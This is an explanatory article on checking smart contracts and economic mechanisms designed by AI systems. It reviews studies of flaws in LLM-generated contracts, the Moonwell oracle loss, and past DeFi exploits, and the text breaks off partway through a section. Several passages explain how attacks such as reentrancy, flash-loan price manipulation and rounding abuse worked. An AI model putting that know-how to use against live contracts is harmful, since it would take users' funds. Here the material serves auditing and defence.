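# Verifying smart contracts and economic mechanisms designed by AI systems

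## What are smart contracts and economic mechanisms, and what does it mean to check one?

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and transfers them according to rules in its code. An economic mechanism is a rule that turns people's bids or reports into an outcome and payments. The standard example is an auction. Many smart contracts are also mechanisms, such as those that run auctions or pay strangers to keep their loans sound. AI systems now write contracts and help design mechanisms. Verifying one of these designs means checking it for exploitable flaws and unintended incentives, preferably before any money depends on it.

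Smart contracts routinely secure more than $100 billion in crypto assets, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). Lending, trading and similar services run by contracts are called decentralised finance, or DeFi. The European Union's banking and securities regulators put DeFi at only 4% of the total market value of crypto-assets (EBA and ESMA, 2025).

### What a transaction does

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions. Many computers each keep a copy and add new transactions to the end without rewriting earlier ones. On Ethereum, the most widely used blockchain for smart contracts, a transaction is a signed instruction from an account. In the simplest case, described in the ethereum.org guide *Transactions*, Bob sends Alice 1 ether (Ethereum's currency). Bob's balance falls by 1.0042 ether, Alice's rises by 1, and the other 0.0042 is the fee for the computation. The network's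 state consists of the balances and data of all accounts, and each valid transaction changes it.

A transaction can also call a contract. Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2026), in *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions*, describe a contract's state as a wallet, which records how much of each asset the contract holds, and a storage, which is a table of named values that persists between transactions. An auction contract might store the highest bid so far, the account that made it and the closing time. When somebody calls one of the contract's functions, the code can check conditions, change the storage, send or receive assets, call other contracts and return an answer. A contract cannot start anything by itself, so if the auction has to close at noon, somebody must send a transaction at noon or later to close it.

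If a condition fails partway through a transaction, the transaction reverts, which means the network discards every change it made but still charges the fee. This protects users from half-finished trades. It also means that an attacker who can fit a whole attempt into one transaction risks little more than the fee.

Once developers have put a contract on Ethereum, nobody can edit the program at that address. *Upgrading smart contracts*, also from ethereum.org, describes five ways around this. A popular one uses a proxy, a contract at a fixed address that keeps the balances and data but forwards every call to a second contract holding the logic. To upgrade, the developers point the proxy at a new logic contract. This lets them fix bugs, but it also lets whoever controls the pointer change the rules for everyone. Some projects therefore add a timelock, a compulsory delay between approving a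 change and applying it. The delay gives users who dislike a change time to leave, though it also holds up urgent repairs.

Losses are usually final for a related reason. Once the network has finalised a block of transactions, altering it would take an attack costing many billions of dollars, according to *Transactions*. The network checks only whether a transaction is valid. A transaction that drains a contract through a flaw is as valid as any other, and there is no bank to reverse it. Thieves sometimes return money, and the issuers of some tokens can freeze those tokens, but users can't count on either.

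### The parts that DeFi is built from

A token is a unit of some asset on a blockchain. Most tokens are contracts that mainly keep a table of how many units each account owns. Some tokens are designed to stay worth one dollar. Others represent a share of a pool of assets, or a vote.

Lending through smart contracts relies on collateral because it works without credit checks or courts. A borrower might lock up $150 worth of ether and borrow $100 in a dollar token. If the contract sets its limit at $120 and the ether's value falls to that level, anybody may pay off the debt and take collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. The contract cannot act on its own, so the discount pays outsiders to watch for weak loans and step in. Werner, Perez and colleagues (2021) call these outsiders keepers in *SoK*, a survey of DeFi and its security.

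The contract needs a price to know that the ether is worth $120, and it can't look one up on a website. Every computer on the network has to get the same result from the same transaction, as the ethereum.org guide *Oracles* explains, and a price that changes from second to second would give them different results. Somebody has to write the price onto the blockchain first. The source a contract reads an outside price from is called its price oracle. It may be one company, or a group of reporters whose median answer the contract uses. Either way, the contract depends on the people who supply the price to get it right and to have good reasons to be honest.

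Another possible source of prices is a market on the blockchain itself. An automated market maker is a contract that holds a pool of two or more tokens and trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. One common formula keeps the product of the two reserves constant. For example, a pool of 10 ether and 20,000 dollar tokens has a product of 200,000 and implies a price of $2,000 per ether. If somebody buys 5 ether, the product must stay the same, so the pool ends with 5 ether and 40,000 dollar tokens (ignoring fees). The buyer has paid $20,000, or $4,000 per ether, and the pool now implies a price of $8,000. The pool is working as designed, and other traders will push the price back down by buying ether elsewhere for $2,000 and selling it to the pool. But a lending contract that reads its price from the pool before then will value ether at four times its price elsewhere.

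Moving the price in a larger pool takes more money, but people can borrow it with a flash loan, which the borrower takes and repays within one transaction. The lender needs no collateral because the whole transaction reverts if the loan isn't repaid. Flash loans have ordinary uses, such as profiting from a price difference between two markets, but they also mean that almost anyone who uses a designer's contract may have a very large sum for the length of one transaction.

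A lending contract also needs settings, such as which collateral to accept and where to put the liquidation limit. Many DeFi projects choose these by governance vote, with one vote per governance token. A proposal can itself be code that runs if it gets enough votes. Anyone can buy or borrow governance tokens, so the voting rule needs checking as much as the lending code does.

These parts call one another, and a contract that is safe on its own can become unsafe when combined with others. Bartoletti and colleagues give the example of a contract that takes bets on a token's future price and reads that price from an automated market maker. Someone with enough capital can move the market price and win the bet. They propose testing whether the surrounding contracts increase the maximum amount an adversary could take from a new contract. If so, the combination fails the test.

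### What makes a rule a mechanism

Leonid Hurwicz, who began the theory of mechanism design in 1960, defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. In an auction of one item, each participant i has a private value v_i, which is what the item is worth to them and which nobody else knows. Each submits a report b_i, in this case a bid, which need not equal their value. The outcome rule decides who gets the item, and the payment rule decides who pays what. A winner who pays p_i has a surplus of v_i − p_i, and a loser who pays nothing has a surplus of 0.

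In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Ann values the item at 10, Ben values it at 6, and both bid their values. Ann wins, pays 6 and keeps a surplus of 4. She could not have done better with a different bid, because any bid above 6 still wins at a price of 6, and any bid below 6 loses and leaves her with nothing. Ben could win only by bidding above 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 6 to him.

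The argument works for any numbers. In the lecture notes *Networks and Markets*, Garg gives the proof by fixing everyone else's bids and calling the highest B. A bidder who wins pays B regardless of their own bid, which only determines whether they win. They want to win when their value is above B and lose when it is below, and bidding their value ensures both without their having to know B. A mechanism is incentive compatible if, under stated assumptions, no participant gains by misreporting.

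If the winner instead pays their own bid, honest bidding is no longer the best strategy. Ann's honest bid of 10 earns her nothing, whereas a bid just above 6 would earn her nearly 4. (This difference, the most a participant could gain by misreporting while the others' reports stay fixed, is called regret.) But Ann doesn't know that Ben will bid 6, so she has to guess how far to lower her bid. If she bids too low, the item goes to Ben, who values it less.

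The result depends on the "stated assumptions". If Ann and Ben agree beforehand that Ben will bid zero, Ann gets the item for nothing. If the seller slips in a fake bid of 9, Ann pays 9. Garg notes that second-price auctions are often described as not "credible" because bidders must trust the seller to report the second-highest bid truthfully. Garg also notes that no one-shot auction is both credible and proof against misreporting by bidders.

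Some goals cannot be achieved by any mechanism. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, written for the general public when Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 economics prize, gives the example of Erika selling a piano to Peter. Both name a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between. Suppose the piano is worth 4 to her and 8 to him. If both report honestly, they trade at 6. If Erika says 7 instead, they trade at 7.5, so she has a reason to exaggerate, and Peter likewise has a reason to understate. When the true values are close together, these distortions prevent trades that would have helped both. In the textbook case, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, trade happens in the best equilibrium only if Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least a quarter. No mechanism can bring about every worthwhile trade if both sides are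 free to walk away and no outsider puts in money. A designer who promises such a mechanism is mistaken, and inspecting the code will not reveal the mistake.

### Three questions inside "is it safe?"

People who ask whether a contract or a market rule is safe may mean any of three things.

Checking a smart contract can mean asking whether its code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the design must or must never do. Much of a specification usually consists of invariants, properties that must hold before and after every transaction, such as "no loan exceeds two-thirds of the value of its collateral". Code can break that rule just by mixing up units. Ethereum has no built-in support for fractional amounts, so programmers store them as whole numbers scaled up by some power of ten, and the compiler can't distinguish amounts on different scales. Whether the code meets its specification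 has a definite answer, at least in principle. Formal verification tries to establish it with a computer-checked mathematical proof that a model of the program meets the specification.

The specification gap is the difference between what was specified and what people wanted or needed. The two-thirds rule, for example, needs a value for the collateral, and the specification may use whatever the price oracle reports. The lenders wanted loans covered by what the collateral would actually sell for. If the price comes from the small pool described above, the code can meet its specification while the lenders lose their money. Nobody can find this gap by looking at the contract alone. Bartoletti and colleagues mention an airdrop contract that lets anybody withdraw its entire balance, which is correct for a giveaway but would be a disaster for a savings account with the same code.

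Part of checking a design is asking whether real participants behave as it assumes. The lending contract assumes that keepers will liquidate weak loans promptly. In a crash, when fees have jumped and the collateral is hard to resell, the discount may be too small to make liquidation worthwhile. The second-price auction assumes that bidders don't collude and that they can work out what the item is worth to them. A proof can use these assumptions about people and markets as premises but cannot establish them.

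The literature often classifies weaknesses differently. Werner and colleagues call a weakness technical if an attacker can exploit it in a single all-or-nothing step, risking only fees, and economic if the attempt takes time and the attacker can lose more than fees. This distinction is useful for judging what an attacker risks, but not for identifying which check failed. In their terms, a lending contract that relies on a price someone moved and restored within one transaction has a technical weakness, even if all its code meets the specification.

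Most projects rely on an audit, a time-limited review of one codebase that aims to find all its serious flaws before the code is used. Auditors mainly compare the code with what it was intended to do, as far as someone has written that down or can explain it. If they miss a flaw, someone may use it to take value or cause loss, which is called an exploit. One measure of a reviewer, human or machine, is recall, the share of known flaws the reviewer finds, which does not account for false alarms.

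### When the designer is an AI system

A model is a trained network, an agent is a model that uses tools over many steps, and "AI system" covers both. The three questions stay the same when an AI system produces the design, but the position of the people checking it changes. A proof that code meets a specification gives the same assurance whoever wrote the code.

AI-generated contracts give reviewers more to check. If a contract takes minutes to write, a team can produce twenty variants of a lending scheme where it used to produce one, but skilled reviewers don't have twenty times as many hours to check them. People also understand each design less well. Someone who writes a contract by hand has normally thought about most of its lines and can say which parts worried them. A generated contract may reach the auditor before anyone has read all of it.

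A harder problem is learning the reasons for a design. A reviewer who finds a liquidation limit of $120 on a $100 loan can ask the engineer why it isn't $130, and the answer (a study of past crashes, or a number copied from another project) helps the reviewer decide what to check next. An AI system may leave no reason, or it may give a fluent one that had little to do with how it arrived at the number, which the reviewer then has to check too. This matters most when reviewers are checking whether the specification matches what people wanted, because they then rely on the designer's account of the purpose. If the same AI system wrote both the specification and the code, both can contain the same misunderstanding, and the code will still match the specification.

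## How sound are the contracts that AI systems write?

Researchers have a model write many contracts and then test them. The easiest test is whether a contract compiles, meaning that standard software can translate it into a form the network can run. But a contract can compile and still let anyone withdraw all the users' money. Recent studies therefore compare how generated contracts and human-written ones behave, or run a scanner, a program that searches code for known types of flaw.

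### Generated code against the original

In *SolBehave*, Delvecchio, Fantazzini and colleagues (2026) deleted the function bodies from 250 contracts already running on Ethereum and had seven models write new ones. The models saw each function's name, access rules and a plain-English description. Each model wrote ten versions of every contract and had one chance to repair any version that didn't compile. All seven were open-weight models (anyone can download them) small enough to run on one graphics card. After repair, the share of versions that compiled ranged from 26.4% to 92.7%, depending on the model.

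The researchers then ran the new versions beside the originals and sent both the same calls. Some calls came from a fuzzer, a program that tries thousands of inputs, here to find one that made the two versions behave differently. Only 31.4% of the function bodies that compiled passed this test, and no model exceeded 35.5%. The other calls were the first 1,000 transactions that users had sent to each contract. On these, code from Google's Gemma-4-31B, the model whose code compiled most often, matched the original 99.6% of the time on whether a call should succeed.

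About two-thirds of Gemma's functions behaved differently from the original in some cases, but almost never in cases that arose in ordinary use. Some of the differences must be harmless, such as a new version rejecting a transfer of zero tokens that the original allowed. Others are the kind an attacker looks for. Delvecchio and colleagues illustrate this with a toy vault whose rewritten withdrawal function omits the check that the user's balance covers the amount. Every honest withdrawal still works, so replaying old transactions would expose the fault only if somebody had already tried to withdraw more than their balance.

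Past transactions also don't call every function. When the researchers generated calls in orders that a contract's design allows, they reached up to one function in six that the recorded transactions had never called. These were typically setup and administration functions reserved for the owner.

The method treats the original contract as correct, so a model that fixes an old bug gets a lower score. The benchmark also consists mostly of tokens and similar contracts with at most 20 state-changing functions. For contracts with more than 25 functions, fewer than 13% of the models' versions compiled.

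Missing checks also appeared in older work. Salzano, Scalabrino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code Similarity*, asked four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write 500 functions from one-line descriptions. Between 20% and 26% of the generated functions behaved like the originals. They were simpler and cheaper to run than the originals, often because the model left out input validation. One-line descriptions rarely mention those checks, so part of the shortfall is due to the prompts.

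### Contracts written from a specification

Goel, Capponi and colleagues (2026), in *SmartEval*, gave the model more information. They started from 9,000 plain-language specifications, averaging about 120 words, each paired with a contract written by an expert. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, performed every step in a separate role. It extracted the requirements, wrote the contract, audited it, repaired it and scored it out of 100 for how well it followed the specification. In a comparison on 300 specifications, the full process produced code that compiled 84.5% of the time, against 49.3% for a single plain request.

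Among the 2,398 contracts with the lowest grades, the most common failure was a logic omission (35.3%), where the code left out a condition or effect in the specification. The second most common was an error in moving between stages (23.4%), such as an escrow contract that can go from "funded" to "paid out" without passing through "delivered". Scores fell as specifications grew, from 87.2 for the simplest group to 71.8 for those with at least eight functions and five stages.

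The generated contracts scored 81.5 on average and the experts' contracts 73.3. The scoring rewards literal adherence to the specification, so an expert who merges two functions or picks a cheaper way to store something loses points. The higher average therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini writes better contracts than experts do. Three doctoral students scored 30 of the generated contracts by the same rules and gave them an average of 81.9, which Goel and colleagues take as support for the automated scores. But similar averages don't establish that the two sets of scores matched on individual contracts. Nobody ran the contracts to see how they behaved, which Goel and colleagues call the most consequential gap for real use.

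### What scanners find

*Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Hassan, 2026) simulates an inexperienced programmer using a coding assistant. The researchers summarised the purpose of about 50 contracts with known flaws and had a separate model rephrase the summaries as a junior developer would, which produced 34 requests. GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and Claude Sonnet-4.5 answered each request about ten times, producing 1,033 contracts. The researchers ran these through Slither, a widely used scanner that checks source code without executing it, and counted a contract as vulnerable if Slither reported at least one problem of low, medium or high severity.

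| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5 | Sonnet-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with at least one finding | 47.4% | 53.2% | over 75% |
| Average length in lines | 33 | 59 | 222 |
| Findings in total | 232 | 294 | 564 |
| Findings per 1,000 lines | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| High-severity findings | 24 | 41 | 16 |
| Reentrancy findings | 48 | 71 | 138 |
| Access-control findings | 10 | 16 | 70 |

Sonnet had the fewest findings per line of code and also the fewest high-severity findings. Its result in the first row is the worst, but its contracts were nearly seven times as long as GPT-4.1's. Four-fifths of all findings were low severity. The most common named flaw for every model was reentrancy, in which a contract sends money before updating its own records, so the recipient can call back and withdraw the same money again.

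Some of the flaws may have come from the requests. One set of requirements that Do and colleagues print is for a contract that manages a list of people owed refunds and cancels the whole transaction if any refund fails. If the contract pays everyone in one transaction, a single recipient whose account refuses payment can block everybody else's refund. The requests also never mentioned security. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) covers software of all kinds that people built by describing it to an AI system. It found vulnerabilities in 91.0% of the applications already in public use, and asking for production-ready code was among the most effective remedies.

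Asking for an audit seems to help as well. In SmartEval, the auditing role found problems of medium or higher severity in 45.9% of first drafts and sent those back for repair, which reduced the share to 13.4%. But the same model wrote, audited and repaired the code, so the repairs could have satisfied the auditor without making the contracts safer. As an independent check, Goel and colleagues ran Slither before and after the repairs. The auditor's count of issues per contract fell by 75%, from 2.8 to 0.7, while Slither's fell by 44%, from 6.4 to 3.6. So the improvement was at least partly real, though the two counts don't cover the same issues.

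Results were similar for older models. Vella, Cinà and colleagues' *Vulnerability Assessment of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts in Ethereum*, presented at a workshop in Bologna in October 2025, tested GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder on 250 contracts (apparently 250 from each model, judging by the percentages). At first, 55% of GPT-4's contracts and 18% of DeepSeek-Coder's failed to compile. After the researchers fixed minor errors by hand, Slither found security problems in about 44% of GPT-4's compiling contracts and 69% of DeepSeek-Coder's. A second scanner, Mythril, which explores the paths a program could take when it runs, again found reentrancy most often, accounting for 34 of 64 findings for GPT-4 and 83 of 130 for DeepSeek-Coder.

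### How far to trust the scanners

A scanner's finding is a reason to inspect the code, but it is sometimes a false alarm. Vella and colleagues give an example from a game contract written by DeepSeek-Coder. Slither flagged the contract for reading prices that are never set, and the researchers say a player could therefore get an item for free, since an unset price counts as zero. But the code they print rejects any purchase where the price is zero, so if the prices are never set, the actual fault is that nobody can buy anything.

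In *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?*, Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali (2026) measured how often scanners err by running six of them on 653 real contracts whose flaws were already known. For reentrancy, Slither missed 1.1% of the flawed contracts and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the safe ones. Mythril missed 80% of the flawed ones, which suggests that it undercounted the flaws in contracts written by GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder.

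When real flaws are rare, a false-alarm rate of 17.8% means that most warnings are false. Suppose 10 contracts in 1,000 have a reentrancy flaw. At these rates, Slither would flag all or nearly all of the 10, along with about 176 of the 990 safe ones, so roughly 95% of its warnings would be wrong. Studies of human-written contracts have found similar proportions. In *Vulnerability anti-patterns in Solidity* (2024), 92% of the warnings from Slither and a similar tool were false. In *Turn the Rudder*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2023) ran five other tools on 139,424 contracts. Manual review of the 21,212 contracts flagged for reentrancy found the flaw in only 34.

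AI-written contracts may well contain more real flaws than contracts in public use. If so, a larger share of the warnings would be correct. Do and colleagues don't report checking their warnings by hand, so nobody knows how many of the flagged contracts an attacker could have robbed.

Scanners also miss most of the flaws that matter in DeFi. Abdelaziz and colleagues report that *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos and colleagues, 2023) examined 127 major attacks and found that 75% fell outside what the tools it tested could detect. They also cite an analysis of 23 professional audits in which automated tools had explicitly found only 4 of 246 vulnerabilities. Scanners look for patterns in code, so they can't detect that a fee is too low or that a price comes from the wrong market. The share of contracts that Slither flags can therefore overstate how many have coding flaws and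 still leave out the errors most likely to cost money.

The models in these studies are also dated. SolBehave, from October 2026, is the most recent study, and it covers only small open-weight models. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so their percentages aren't estimates for those models. Better models may well leave out fewer checks, but it's less clear that they will choose the right price source, because that depends on facts outside the code. The benchmarks offer little evidence on this. SmartEval's specifications, for instance, include no contracts that depend on a price oracle, though the best-known loss linked to AI-written contract code came from a price oracle.

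### The Moonwell loss

Moonwell is a lending service that runs mainly on Base and Optimism, two networks built on top of Ethereum. It accepts as collateral a token called cbETH, which the exchange Coinbase issues and which represents ether that is earning rewards for helping to secure the network. The rewards accumulate inside the token, so in February 2026 one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. To get the price in dollars, a contract has to multiply that ratio by the dollar price of ether:

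1.12 ether per cbETH × about $1,960 per ether ≈ $2,200 per cbETH

On 15 February Moonwell carried out a governance proposal that changed the price oracles for its markets. The routine upgrade was meant to let the project keep some of the profit that traders make from price updates. The new setting for cbETH didn't multiply the token's exchange rate against ETH by the dollar price of ETH, so the contract took the exchange rate as a price in dollars and valued each token at $1.12.

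Suppose a borrower had put up 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $10,000. Moonwell now valued that collateral at $11.20, so a liquidator could pay off about $11 of the loan and take all 10 tokens. The borrower would still have the $10,000 but would lose $22,000 of collateral, and Moonwell would be left with an unsecured loan of about $9,989.

Rekt's *Moonwell*, the fullest account of the incident, reports that automated liquidators began liquidating positions in the same block of transactions as the change. They took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million. Some other users put up a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price. Four minutes after the change, Moonwell's risk manager cut the limit on new cbETH borrowing to almost nothing, but the liquidations went on. Correcting the price required a vote and a timelock, a delay that normally protects users from harmful changes.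 Together these took five days, and nobody could bypass them, according to Moonwell's post-mortem in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*.

Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of bad debt (loans that collateral no longer covered) across eleven assets. Separately, roughly 181 borrowers lost about $2.68 million, according to a summary of the recovery plan on the site of the exchange MEXC. Moonwell proposed to repay $310,000 of this at once and the rest over a year out of future income.

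### Who made the mistake?

Two days later the smart contract auditor Pashov posted that "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code", as ForkLog reported. The evidence was a line in the project's public code history that named Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, as co-author of the change. Many people called the incident the first loss from "vibe-coded" contracts.

That line shows that the model took part, but not who chose the price source. According to Rekt, the edits recorded as Claude's fixed the handling of a number type, avoided deploying the same contract twice, removed an unused import and added a test that the reported price is greater than zero. None of these edits introduced the faulty setting, but Rekt still concludes that "the AI made the error". On the listed evidence, it's safer to say that Claude worked on the code around the price and didn't notice that the price was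 wrong.

No one else caught the misconfiguration either. GitHub's Copilot, another AI system, reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, none about it. Human reviewers approved the change, and 99.1% of the governance vote favoured it. Pashov later softened the charge, saying even senior developers could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. The remaining criticism was that Moonwell hadn't tested the change rigorously enough.

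Moonwell had lost money to pricing errors before. In October 2025 a gap between its price feeds and market prices during a crash left it with $1.7 million of bad debt. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* describes how, in November, the project's price oracle valued one token of a different kind at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion, and an attacker began borrowing against it within 30 seconds. The accounts of these two losses don't mention AI-written code. Moonwell had good reason after them to reject implausible prices, but in February it still had no check that did so.

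The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists Moonwell as an AI incident. Its explanation, which is labelled as AI-generated and not an official view, is that an AI system helped write the code, although a person could have made the same error. AI's involvement is a reasonable basis for the listing, but it doesn't establish whether the loss would have happened without AI.

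AI may have contributed less directly, by adding to the amount of code people had to review. Protos reports that the contributor who submitted the change had made more than 1,000 recorded code changes in a week. That is over 140 a day, too much financial code for anyone to read carefully. The faulty setting was also submitted among tidy, sensible edits, and reviewers may check code less closely when it looks carefully written.

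### The test that was missing

Claude's own test passed because 1.12 is greater than zero. Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy pointed out that the project had tests, but "no test case for price sanity". Such a test compares the price under the new setting with a price from an independent source and fails if the two are too far apart. The false price was 99.95% below the true one, so even a test with a 90% tolerance would have caught it. The developers didn't need an independent source here, because the upgrade wasn't supposed to change any price. They could have applied it to a copy of the network and compared every market's price before and after.

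Moonwell could also have set the live contract to reject any price that moved too far at once. This is harder to get right, because if ether really did halve in an hour, a strict limit would stop liquidations just when lenders needed them. A test before the vote doesn't carry that risk.

Ohtamaa noted that Claude can write tests like this, but the expected price has to come from somewhere other than the code under test. If the model derives that price from the faulty setting, it will get 1.12 and the test will pass despite the error. A formal specification that a model writes along with the code can go wrong in the same way.

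## What have past exploits shown that a check must catch?

A price test would have caught Moonwell's mistake, but contracts have lost money in many other ways. The table lists eight older exploits. The first four are code failures, in which the code didn't do what its developers meant. The last four are economic failures, in which the code mostly ran as written but its rules made it profitable to take other people's money.

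| Exploit | Date | Loss | Review or warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO | June 2016 | 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million | Review by a security firm |
| Parity wallets | July and November 2017 | About $30 million stolen, then about $150 million frozen | Review of an earlier version |
| Euler | March 2023 | About $197 million, nearly all later returned | Ten audits by six firms |
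| Balancer | November 2025 | Over $120 million | Several reviews in 2021 and 2022 |
| bZx | February 2020 | About $1 million in two incidents | An audit, and a researcher's warning in 2019 |
| MakerDAO | March 2020 | $8.3 million of ether sold for almost nothing | Several audits and formal verification |
| Beanstalk | April 2022 | About $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million | An audit that predated a crucial change |
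| Mango Markets | October 2022 | About $110 million, of which $67 million came back | Reportedly a user's warning months earlier |

### Code that didn't do what its authors meant

The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum whose members voted on what to finance, raised about $150 million in the spring of 2016. Members who disagreed with the majority could leave and take their share of the ether. The function for leaving moved money out before it set the member's balance to zero, and one of its payments let the recipient's code run in between. This flaw is called reentrancy, and scanners now report it more often than any other in AI-written contracts.

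Suppose ten members have each put in 10 ether. One of them leaves and manages to withdraw a second time before the contract updates its records. The contract has then paid out 20 ether, so it holds 80 and owes the other nine members 90. The property it has broken is simple:

ether held ≥ total owed to members

A test with an ordinary recipient would never have exposed the flaw, because such a recipient only accepts the payment. The check has to include recipients whose code calls back into the contract when that does the most damage.

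The DAO's reviewers had mostly worried about flaws other than reentrancy. Three weeks before the theft, the researchers Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir and Emin Gün Sirer called for a moratorium because of flaws in the voting rules. For example, members who voted couldn't leave until the vote ended, which discouraged opponents from voting. Their list of flaws didn't include reentrancy. Other programmers described reentrancy publicly about a week before the theft, and The DAO's developers replied that its money was not at risk.

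The Parity wallets failed to restrict who could change their owners. Parity, a software company, offered a wallet contract for several owners, none of whom could spend the money alone. To save on fees, each wallet kept little code of its own and forwarded calls to a shared library contract. The library function that recorded a new wallet's owners didn't check whether the wallet already had owners, so anyone could use it to take over an existing wallet. In July 2017 a thief emptied three wallets this way. Volunteers used the same flaw to empty hundreds of others before they could be robbed, then returned the money.

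The property to check here is that only a wallet's current owners can change its list of owners. The next day, Parity released a corrected library that allowed each wallet to be set up only once. But the library was itself a contract, and nobody had set it up. In November a user did so, became its owner and destroyed it, which left 587 wallets unable to move their ether. A contributor had suggested in August that Parity set up the library, and the company had recorded this as a future improvement.

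A reviewer could have read the corrected source code, confirmed that setup could run only once, and still missed the November failure, because it depended on the state of one deployed contract. A check therefore has to cover how developers deploy and connect the contracts as well as how the code behaves when they do so correctly.

Euler, a lending service, lost its money through a seemingly harmless function that let users donate part of their deposit to Euler's reserves. Every other function that reduced a user's collateral checked afterwards that the rest still covered the user's debt. The donation function didn't, so borrowers could deliberately make themselves insolvent. Euler also gave liquidators a larger discount the further an account's collateral fell short of its debt, so someone who controlled both the borrower and the liquidator could profit at other users' expense.

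Euler added the function in July 2022, after most of its audits. One auditor did review the change and missed the problem, and the function then sat in public view for eight months with a $1 million reward on offer for serious bugs. A checker could have exposed it with a rule that covers all functions at once:

for every function and every account, if the account's collateral covers its debt before the call, it still does after the call (at unchanged prices)

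A rule that every function must satisfy is stronger than a list of checks for each function because it also applies to functions added later. A programmer who adds one doesn't have to remember the rule, as long as somebody runs the check again.

### A small error that took years to matter

Balancer ran pools for trading tokens, much like the automated market makers described earlier. Contracts calculate in whole numbers, so when a division leaves a remainder, the code must round the result up or down. If it rounds in the pool's favour, the trader loses a tiny amount. On 3 November 2025 an attacker exploited a calculation that rounded in the trader's favour. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts the loss at more than $100 million across nine networks. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) gives more than $125 million, including losses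 at projects that had copied Balancer's code, with about $45 million reportedly recovered.

The error was usually one of the smallest units a token has. Certora (2025), a company that sells formal verification, explains that a trade could leave the pool's measure of its total holdings slightly too low. The difference is negligible in most situations, but an attacker could temporarily reduce the pool's holdings to a few units, and an error of one unit then matters a good deal. The price of a share in the pool depended on the same measure, so shares became too cheap.

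Trail of Bits had come close to finding this weakness. The firm reviewed Balancer three times in 2021 and found several rounding problems in the first review, before the one later exploited was in the code. In October 2021 it reported a rounding issue in a related type of pool but couldn't tell whether anyone could profit from it, so it marked the finding "undetermined severity". In September 2022 it reviewed the type of pool that the attacker later drained, but the library containing the faulty calculation was out of scope. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) say that their audit firm, OpenZeppelin, also audited earlier versions, before Balancer introduced the weakness.

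In 2021, few people in the industry regarded rounding as a serious risk, and an auditor with hundreds of small oddities to sort through has to put most of them aside. The danger became clearer when a rounding flaw drained the lender Hundred Finance in 2023 and the same flaw caused one of 2024's largest losses, at Sonne Finance. Trail of Bits, which rated the arithmetic in one set of Balancer's pools "Moderate" in 2021, would now rate code without a full rounding strategy "Weak". It recommends that projects revisit their tests after every new kind of attack, because attackers reuse methods that work.

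The firm also says that the usual rule, "rounding must favor the protocol", is no longer enough. A developer can apply it to each operation separately and still miss what happens when a user combines several. A more useful property to check is that no series of deposits, trades and withdrawals by one person leaves that person with more of one token and no less of any other (counting shares in the pool as a token). Checking this doesn't require guessing in advance which rounding step matters. But the number of possible sequences is enormous, and a tool that tries random ones may never reach the unusual state in which the error grows.

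A checker can state the properties in these four cases in terms of balances, owners and debts, so whether a program satisfies them has a definite answer that doesn't depend on opinions about markets. But the check must allow for interrupted calls and hostile recipients, examine the contracts as deployed, cover every function and follow long sequences of operations. It also has to be repeated, because Parity, Euler and Balancer all lost money through code that they had changed or added after earlier reviews.

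### When moving a price pays

Economic failures need a different kind of check. bZx, a lending service that also let customers trade with borrowed money, lost money twice in four days in February 2020. In the second incident, its code valued a token meant to be worth $1 at about $2 and lent against that value. The code took the price from small markets on the blockchain, where someone had just pushed it up with borrowed funds.

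The first incident is harder to classify. bZx carried out a customer's large trade in a market too small for it, so the trade moved the price and bZx overpaid with its lenders' money. The code failed to run a check that should have rejected the position, but the loss also depended on how little money it took to move that market. The security researcher Sam Sun had publicly described a similar weakness in bZx in September 2019. bZx fixed the case Sun reported but kept using prices that a large trade could move.

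The property that bZx needed compares two sums of money:

cost of moving the price > extra borrowing that the false price allows

In the pool from the first section, a buyer paid $20,000 for 5 ether and raised the price from $2,000 to $8,000. The 5 ether are worth $10,000 elsewhere, so the buyer loses $10,000 if other traders correct the price before the buyer can sell back. A contract that lends up to two-thirds of the pool's price will now lend $5,333 against each ether, which is $3,333 more than the ether is worth. Anyone who borrows the maximum against more than 3 ether therefore gains more than the $10,000 it cost to move the price.

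A designer can limit the total the contract lends against that price, but the checker then has to repeat the calculation for price moves of every size. If the buyer can sell the ether back to the pool within the same transaction, the attack costs little more than fees, and no useful limit is low enough to make it unprofitable. The contract then needs another price, such as an average over a longer period or one from several larger markets.

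An attacker can use a flash loan to fund a purchase that moves a price. ChainCatcher, citing figures from the bug-bounty company Immunefi, reports that the share of DeFi losses involving flash loans has fallen from 54% to under 1%. Designers seem to have learned from cases like bZx, but an attacker can also move a price with their own money, as happened at Mango.

### When the bidders don't turn up

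MakerDAO issues a dollar token called Dai to people who lock up collateral. In 2020 it auctioned the collateral behind weak loans to keepers, who competed to offer the most Dai. An offer won if nobody outbid it within ten minutes.

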